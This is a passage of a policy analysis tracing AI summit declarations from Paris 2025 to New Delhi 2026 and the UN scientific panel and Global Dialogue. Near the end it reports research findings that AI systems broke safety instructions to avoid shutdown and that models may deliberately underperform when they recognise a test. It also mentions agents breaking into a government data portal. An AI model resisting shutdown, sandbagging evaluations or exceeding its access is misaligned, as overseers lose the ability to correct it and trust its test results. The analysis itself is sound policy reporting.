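Vice President JD Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) records his four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would use AI to create jobs.

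Much of the speech was about European law. Vance complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's data protection rules burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He said his government would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. But he still wanted "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged the creation of AI, a softer position than the American delegation took in New Delhi a year later.

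Vance acknowledged that not all safety concerns should "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But in his best-known line, he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Vance's speech is a puzzling explanation for refusing to sign. The statement imposed no regulation, and the French had already removed nearly everything he might have called hand-wringing. CSIS observed that he and Macron agreed on playing down risk and promoting investment.

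The United States gave no immediate reason for its refusal, but accounts from people near the negotiations suggest two. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that American officials had pushed to remove the language about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI; both words appear in the statement's title. In *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The two accounts are compatible. The statement's six priorities included strengthening international cooperation on governance, and the signatories also reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel.

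The French organisers had expected the Americans to abstain, a source close to them told Reuters, according to PYMNTS. The statement was the first international document drafted since Donald Trump's return to office, as Worldcrunch pointed out, so refusing to sign it was an easy way to show that American policy had changed.

### The British refusal

Downing Street said Britain did not sign because the declaration did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported.

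Both complaints fit the text. The statement mentions the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and several other bodies without setting out which should do what. The working group's map might have helped, but it was no longer in the statement. The statement also does not discuss AI-assisted attacks or weapons, and a government that had put biological and cyber misuse at the centre of its own summit could reasonably object to that.

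Britain's official complaint that the text was too weak doesn't seem to fully explain its refusal to sign, since a government can usually sign a non-binding text and say it should be stronger. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. One person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", almost the opposite of the official complaint, and a British government source told Reuters that Britain had been unable to amend some of the language.

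Members of both Houses of Parliament tried to find out which language in the text Britain had objected to. In a written answer in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister Feryal Clark said only that Britain had worked hard on the text and could not agree to "all parts" of it. In April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, answering for the government, offered to write to her with "precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). When Lord Effingham raised the refusal in July, another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February statement almost word for word in a written reply.

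### Did Britain follow the United States?

The two governments refused the same text on the same day, and many people assumed that Britain was trying to please Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey reported this speculation. UKAI, a British AI trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". A Downing Street spokesman denied any link, saying "This isn't about the US." According to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, the Prime Minister's spokesperson also claimed to be unaware of the American reasons or position. That claim is hard to take literally, because both countries had been invited to sign the same text and the press was already reporting American objections to it.

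But Britain's other decisions that week do not look like imitation of the United States. It joined a separate coalition on sustainable AI, so it is unlikely to have shared the American dislike of the word "sustainable". The coalition had 91 partners, including ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Britain also backed statements on cybersecurity and on AI's effects on the workforce. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised not to soften online safety rules to appease Washington and said that mandatory AI testing would go ahead, including for American companies, though Vance's speech encouraged neither policy.

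Both governments objected to the treatment of global governance, apparently for different reasons. The Americans thought there was too much of it, while the British complained that nobody could tell what it meant in practice. Both also wanted economic growth from AI. A month earlier, the British government had published a plan to make the country an "AI superpower", according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. On the day of the refusal, a Downing Street spokesman spoke of the balance between "opportunity and security".

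Britain probably had real objections but might have signed anyway if the United States had. The US refusal made it easier for Britain to refuse too, and signing would have isolated Britain from its closest ally. No public document settles this. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern with national security but would also have pleased the US government.

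### What China gained and gave up

China had signed at Bletchley but had signed neither government text at Seoul. The Paris statement suited China better than the Seoul texts. It put development and capacity-building near the top, gave the UN a prominent place and did not mention outside testing of frontier models. It also listed the World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, among the next milestones.

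The statement's support for open AI models was also useful to China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release their models openly, and the Chinese government argues that this spreads AI's benefits globally. In an exchange with Yoshua Bengio reported in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying said that open models could be easier to regulate. Bengio answered that they could also be easier to exploit, though he accepted that outsiders can spot their problems more easily. The signatories did not address that disagreement and supported open models that complied with each country's own framework.

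Signing required little of China. It promised no tests, disclosures or limits on its companies, and the footnote on civil uses excluded its military from the statement. The most awkward phrases for Beijing were probably those calling for AI that is "human rights based" and for the protection of human rights, but China had accepted a reference to human rights at Bletchley, and nobody would check compliance. The state news agency Xinhua openly repeated the human rights phrase in China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025).

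In return, China looked cooperative on a day when the United States did not. Vance warned other countries that working with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", while the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. Zhang said China wanted to work with other nations on AI security, and his government then signed the text, which the Americans did not. That contrast must have been worth more to Beijing than anything in the text's six paragraphs.

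### The "missed opportunity"

Safety researchers sharply criticized the summit. Bengio said science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity, though part of his complaint was that it did too little to keep AI under democratic countries' control. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign.

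The arrangements in Paris support much of this criticism. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how organisations hastily booked hotels to hold sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks. Although more than 100 people had contributed to the new *International AI Safety Report*, it was discussed in a back room. CSIS noted that none of the companies that had met their Seoul commitments presented a safety framework on the main stage, which they used to show new products.

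People who wanted attention on present-day harms were not much happier. The heads of the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of large technology companies, supported the French push for public-interest AI but expected it to fail unless governments confronted the market power of a few firms (*Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*). They also argued that the promised productivity gains depended on devaluing and displacing workers. These subjects had been outside Bletchley's scope, and in Paris they were on the programme but led to no firm commitment.

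The organisers answered that AI needed the support of far more people than a safety meeting would attract. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls for commitment from companies, researchers, students, states and campaign groups. Rebecca Finlay, who served on the summit's steering committee and runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, defended "widening the aperture" in the Partnership's *AI Action Summit*. She told Axios that the right conversations on safety were happening because the right people had come, even if the official results showed no tangible progress.

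This is a serious argument, since 58 states signed in Paris compared with 28 at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found a consensus that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI.

A broad agenda explains why the French added energy and jobs to the statement, but not why they took out catastrophic harm. They could have repeated the Bletchley warning in one sentence, and 22 of the 28 Bletchley states signed in Paris. The broader agenda also failed to win over the United States, whose signature mattered most for frontier safety. The Americans reportedly objected to inclusivity, sustainability and multilateralism, all of which the French had made more prominent. Given how Vance opened his speech, the Trump administration might well have refused a narrow safety text too, but the French never tried one.

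Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. They preferred to rely on the UN and other existing bodies. By then, India was already expected to host the next summit.

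## New Delhi, February 2026: a development agenda that both the US and China signed

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and the organisers built the programme around development. They chose three guiding principles, or "sutras": people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, called "chakras", came under these principles and covered skills, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Indian Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

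IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, explained the choice of themes in a background note. Governments had already adopted many sets of AI principles through the G20, the UN and other bodies, but a few countries and companies still held most of the means of building AI. India wanted this summit to produce "measurable impact" instead of another political statement.

### What India asked for on behalf of developing countries

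The note gives India's view of what developing countries need, and few of them have an IT industry like India's. But it makes the specific complaint that compute is expensive and concentrated in a few places. India subsidises compute at home, which a poorer government could not easily do. The Press Information Bureau reported that researchers and start-ups could rent time on more than 38,000 advanced chips for under 100 rupees an hour, less than half the usual world price.

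The complaint about data and languages is that developers train models on material from a small part of the world, so the models work badly elsewhere. Many indigenous languages barely feature in AI systems. India pointed to its Kisan e-Mitra voice chatbot, which handles over 20,000 queries a day from farmers in 11 regional languages. On skills, IndiaAI argued that developing countries lack the training systems to help workers whose jobs AI changes or removes.

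India's development agenda overlapped with safety because India also wanted a say in oversight. IndiaAI warned of a two-tier world in which only technologically advanced regions could oversee AI effectively, because only they had the tools to test models before release and audit them afterwards. A government without those tools has to rely on developers or other governments to judge whether a model is safe.

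### The declaration

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each working group. In each one the governments describe a goal and then "take note of" or "recognize" something voluntary:

- the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy
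- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note
- the International Network of AI for Science Institutions
- a platform for exchanging lessons on AI and "social empowerment"
- guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development
- guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, with a playbook on infrastructure

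The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. It contains no deadlines, and no government promised money, chips or data. Even the Charter, which addresses India's main complaint, had endorsements from only 25 countries and international organisations, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

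The Impact Commons is further along. Singh and Mittal, whose think tank helped build it, describe an entry on Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with a similar legal tradition. Each entry lists what a project cost and what staff and partners it needed. Singh and Mittal want the collection to include failures too, and warn that it will become outdated without permanent funding.

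The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "safe" or "risk". The closest section is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to public trust and say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation". On a generous reading, "security aspects" could include AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it is much harder to read the phrase as covering loss of control.

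On 8 February the Press Information Bureau was still calling the working group "Safe and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which seems to have become the Trusted AI Commons. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the new heading and matches the final version apart from corrections to spelling and grammar. So the governments had settled the wording more than a week before the hosts delayed publication, and the delay was only to collect signatures.

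### Who signed

When India released the declaration on 21 February, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The ministry has since added Colombia to its list, bringing the total to 90 countries and the two organisations. Some accounts give 92 countries, which counts the organisations twice.

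The list includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. It also includes 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Only 22 of them had signed in Paris.

Only twelve African countries signed, which is few for a summit about the Global South. Nigeria and South Africa did not sign, while all 27 EU members did. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit, so more than a quarter of the participants did not sign at first. No public record explains why, and some may not have finished their paperwork.

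### What the companies promised

AI companies made separate promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, including Amazon. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

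The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to do more to test their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

Neither promise replaces the companies' Seoul commitment to stop work on a model that they could not make safe enough. But Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the new commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on risk. The summit was a natural occasion to ask why several Seoul signatories still had not published their safety frameworks, but the companies instead received a new and easier list of commitments. The promise on languages could still help with safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Bengali.

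### Why the United States and China could both sign

A year earlier in Paris, American officials had reportedly objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and to the language on multilateralism, but they did not object to any of these in New Delhi.

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Cooperation on governance is one of six priorities; support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Neither "governance" nor the UN appears; governments will work together "while respecting national sovereignty" |
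| Sustainability | In the title and the priorities | The word is absent; governments stress "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Inclusion | In the title and the priorities | The word is absent; the heading is "Access for Social Empowerment" |
| Risk | One mention, about information integrity | No mention |
| Safety | "Safe" is one of seven adjectives; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | No mention of safety or of earlier summits |
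| Human rights | Among the stated aims | No mention |
| Market concentration | A wish to avoid it | No mention |

India's own programme had included several of the missing words. On 8 February, one working group was called "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", and IndiaAI had used "Sustainable AI" as a theme in its note and complained at length about the concentration of AI in a few companies. No public document shows who asked for the changes. The pattern suggests that the Indian drafters removed whatever might deter the Americans, though Singh and colleagues say that India did not push to include safety in the declaration.

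Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. The American government opposes binding international rules and new governing bodies, and a text that repeatedly used the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" proposed neither. This must be part of the answer, but not all of it, because the Paris statement was also non-binding.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation, which also included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). His rejection of global governance, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), was part of a longer argument aimed at the countries India wanted to represent. He said AI governance "must be local" because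 it has to serve particular people. He complained that forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and claimed that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He told governments to avoid international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", though the declaration his own government signed was largely symbolic.

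To promote American AI exports, Kratsios also announced new AI financing programmes at several American agencies and a World Bank fund, a scheme to include partner countries' own firms in American export packages, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies. These offers only partly answer India's complaint about compute, because its access to chips still depends on American rules. Kratsios reminded his audience that President Trump had scrapped an earlier rule that put India in a second tier of buyers, but Washington could restrict India's access again with a new rule.

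China's reasons are harder to document. Perrigo reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, perhaps partly because it fell in the week of the Chinese New Year and partly because India is a strategic rival. But the text suited China's long-standing position that every country has a right to develop AI. The governments backed wider access to AI resources, spoke well of open-source applications and promised to respect national sovereignty. They did not mention outside testing of frontier models, the subject of earlier summit texts that China had not backed. Both China and the US could read the passage on access as an invitation to supply other countries with their own technology.

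Britain also signed, which is hard to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing in Paris. It had officially complained about how the Paris declaration handled global governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration is even vaguer on both. Britain may have objected to particular words in the Paris text that India later left out, or it may have been more willing to sign once the United States was signing too.

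### Do other subjects crowd out safety?

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's main text and found that they fell steadily, from 15 at Bletchley to none in New Delhi. People who want the summits to concentrate on severe risks can point to this decline.

| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | China | References to AI safety | Most concrete results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
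| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | 15 | A separate plan for governments to test frontier models; a scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders' text) | 10 | Signed | Did not sign | 14 | Companies' promise to stop above a risk threshold; a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | Refused | Signed | 6 | Observatories on energy and jobs; a public-interest AI platform |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Signed | Signed | 0 | A collection of AI uses; companies' promises on usage data and languages |

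Word counts are a crude measure, but the results in the last column changed in the same way. The first two summits produced arrangements for finding out whether a frontier model is dangerous, and the last two did not. Meanwhile, the leading developers were expressing more concern in public. Perrigo reported that in New Delhi Sam Altman of OpenAI said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI with general human abilities could arrive within five.

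The defence of the development agenda is that most countries have no frontier lab and no reason to attend a meeting about one. Brookings argued that the turn towards spreading AI reflects a widespread fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that it was good for the world if people stopped seeing AI as only a race between the United States and China. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked that the hosts had made it "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing".

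Attendance offers at most weak support for this view. Twenty-two heads of state or government came to New Delhi, and total attendance was 300,000 by Brookings' estimate and about 600,000 by Singh and colleagues'. India admitted the public and Britain had not, so comparing turnout reveals little about what governments want. Nearly every country invited to Britain's narrow safety summit signed its declaration, including Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria. Kenya and Rwanda also signed in New Delhi, but Nigeria did not.

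The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. The New Delhi agenda was about as broad as the Paris one, but the drafters had removed the contentious words. The American signature therefore doesn't show that a development agenda persuades states to sign.

The New Delhi declaration provides no evidence about compliance, because it gives governments almost nothing to comply with on either safety or development. On development, the governments took note of playbooks but made no firm promises, such as a quantity of compute or a fund for training, which suggests that development did not simply crowd out safety. Singh and colleagues report more than $200 billion of investment announcements around the summit, but the big ones, such as Reliance's $110 billion over seven years, were for data centres in India. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still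 waiting for a discussion of job losses, power supply and the effects on artists.

It seems more likely, then, that the text was generic because India was seeking signatures. A sentence about catastrophic harm would have fitted easily into a declaration with seven sections, but the US might then have refused to sign, given what Kratsios thought of talk about risk. The wider agenda still matters because it takes up time and attention. Safety was discussed in New Delhi, but mostly outside the negotiated text. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report*, and Brookings described sessions on how to test models that outgrow existing benchmarks.

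Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that broad participation matters much. He told Perrigo that so few countries build frontier systems that there is little need to consult the others. This is close to right for limits on training, but less convincing for accidents and attacks, which can reach any country, as Australia found when OpenAI's agents broke into one of its government data portals. Countries that don't build frontier systems still need warnings and some ability to test models themselves. IndiaAI had asked for testing tools in its background note, and a summit could offer them as both development aid and safety policy. If it is funded, the Trusted AI Commons would be a small step in that direction.

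### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The hosts have brought back the word "safe", at least in the publicity. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit as the government's delegate. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, a yearly UN conference in the same city, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

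The Swiss plan a smaller summit than India's. They have budgeted about six million francs and promised that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). They would rather have ministers responsible for AI attend than heads of government, because they hope for more concrete discussions, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). They also want to emphasize the participation of developing countries, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.

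Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, is aiming for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). No earlier host had publicly planned a text across two summits. Rösti also wants as little regulation as possible and would leave most standards to companies. Bharadwaj, one of the Carnegie India essayists, had suggested that Switzerland start talks on an international body, modelled on CERN, to audit AI models for countries that cannot afford their own audits. The Swiss government's announcements do not mention such a body and leave open whether the declaration will deal with severe risks.

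## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Each AI summit starts almost from scratch, because a new host can drop whatever the previous one included. UN member states tried to create something more lasting in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they agreed to establish a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set out how the two bodies would work in resolution 79/325, which it adopted on 26 August 2025.

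The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) separates science from politics. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs on single subjects.

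The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there, and governments discuss it. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write the summary, so no government has to sign anything.

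### The bargaining over the resolution

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised their leadership at the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025 (Guterres, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), shows how much the states changed the text over the summer.

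| Subject | Draft, June 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members' conflicts of interest | The Assembly "encourages" candidates to disclose them | Candidates must disclose them |
| Nationality of panel members | Geographic balance, with no cap | At most two members with the same nationality or affiliation |
| Capacity-building | Two words, "capacity gaps" | A paragraph on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills |
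| Open AI models | No mention | One of the Dialogue's subjects |
| Panel's updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year |
| What follows from the Dialogue | A chapter in a later UN review | Governments negotiate "common understandings" on priorities in 2027 |

The cap on nationality reassured other countries that Americans and Chinese would not fill the panel, which could easily have happened if members had been chosen only for their expertise in frontier AI. The longer passage on capacity-building gave developing countries what they had been asking for at the summits. The change in the last row is probably the most important, because it requires the co-chairs of the 2027 session to seek an agreed text from governments. Without it, the Dialogue would have produced only summaries.

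Negotiators also tightened the exclusion of military AI with each draft. In the June version, they used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. In the next draft, dated 24 June, they wrote that the resolution "does not touch" military AI. By the 17 July draft, they had extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and they kept that wording in the resolution. Under the looser wording, the panel might have argued that it could study how armies use civilian models. It can still study cyberattacks and biological weapons in private hands.

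The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record. The Trump administration could have called for one but did not. When the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members six months later, the United States objected, and the appointments went to a vote. That same month in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether, so a better-drafted mandate would probably not have won US support.

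### Forty members and a first report

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

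The panel's members took office in February 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters the same day that the panel had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. The first full report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because every contested finding had to satisfy scientists from very different countries. The members endorsed the report as a whole only in broad terms, and none had to agree with every point, but they negotiated its alarming passages more than the rest before keeping them.

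On frontier models, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was most critical of how little people outside the companies can see. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel also found that companies set their own risk thresholds and no outsider checks them, a weakness also present in the Seoul commitments. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

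The tests themselves are unreliable, so better access would not solve everything. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training, in which case a high score proves little. It may also recognise that it is being tested and, if it can deceive people, could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to assess, and they can interact with one another in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

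The panel reported that AI systems in laboratory experiments had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow instructions. It judged current oversight unable to manage the risk of losing control of such systems. These findings weaken the case for relying on a pledge to test dangerous models before release, because a government could keep the pledge, submit an honest report and still be wrong about the model.

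The report's most vivid evidence concerns cybersecurity. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos and similar models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that specialists value for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending two malformed packets. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability, so the developers limited access to selected organisations. This was a reasonable precaution, but it let a few companies decide which institutions could repair their systems first.

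The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. Its own report is an example. It noted that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The figures stopped in May, and scores have since risen much further. A yearly report cannot keep up with this pace, though the panel's shorter briefs may help. It issued one on capacity-building in November.

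### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. The US government had just let Anthropic restore two models that it had earlier made the company withdraw, and an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommending policy was not the panel's role. Doing so, he said, would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

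An AFP reporter cited the UN's climate panel as a precedent, saying it had spent decades explaining the science without prescribing policy and that, in her view, this had not worked. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries and said that people who had seen it advised keeping the two cleanly separate.

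His argument is sound, though limited, and the resolution gave the co-chairs little choice anyway. But the panel did not maintain the separation consistently. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems and that agentic AI is a change that "demands action", which most people would call recommendations. The panel was careful mainly about the questions on which governments disagree most, such as who should have the power to test a model or block its release.

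Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors have also questioned the panel's independence. The title of their critique, published in Tech Policy Press a week after the preliminary report and listed by Tanner and colleagues, states that the report "does not establish its independence".

The resolution leaves room for doubt about the panel's independence from AI companies. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and keep the disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them or members with conflicts to stand aside. It bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies. It also encourages private companies to help fund the panel, provided the UN makes the contributions public. The protections against government influence are stronger. Members do not represent their countries, and the Secretary-General draws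 up the list of candidates from an open call, though he must consider governments' nominations.

### What governments wanted from the Dialogue

The organisers consulted for six months before the first session and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Tanner and colleagues reported that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

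The split between governments and other respondents is the clearest evidence so far of why discussion in a universal forum tends to move away from frontier risk, but the respondents were not a representative sample of any group. A government that ranks capacity-building first may well rank safety second, so the result does not prove that governments are indifferent to safety. Most UN members are developing countries with no frontier lab, so any ranking that counts governments equally will reflect their needs.

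The two priorities also overlap, as India's request for testing tools had shown. The panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess a frontier model.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July under Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. It had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries with and without AI capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

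Accounts of the attendance differ. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That is hard to believe, since 90 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. He may have relied on an older count, such as the UN trade body's figure of 118 countries outside the main discussions on governing AI.

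The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and using the technology in ways that preserve liberty. The EU sent Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top official for digital policy, who called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

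China, which prefers the UN to Western-led forums, was also active in the practical work around the Dialogue. It was one of more than 20 countries that had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). At AI for Good, a neighbouring UN conference, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and means of evaluating models. The offer is interesting because China had not joined the texts on testing at Bletchley and Seoul, but it gives foreigners no right to test Chinese models.

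In his opening speech, Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities, arguing that it "travels with the technology" when countries align on how to test systems and measure risk, according to a United Nations press release. Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired one of the sessions, said the world had enough AI principles and now needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented" (United Nations transcript). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for existing commitments to come with financing and measurable progress.

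The co-chairs' summary was closer to the South Centre's concerns. CADE listed the summary's recurring themes as the AI divide, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. It also reported calls for more investment in compute, data and skills. The list of themes does not include frontier model testing or loss of control, although the panel had just presented its findings on both.

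Tanner and colleagues reported that experts who met later in July to discuss the session were divided. Some thought the panel's report had moved the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and that developing countries had gained their first real opportunity to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

### The subject the UN left out

Guterres himself spoke about military AI in Geneva despite the limit on the subject. He called for worldwide controls and warned that chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield (Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). Governments, however, had to discuss the subject elsewhere.

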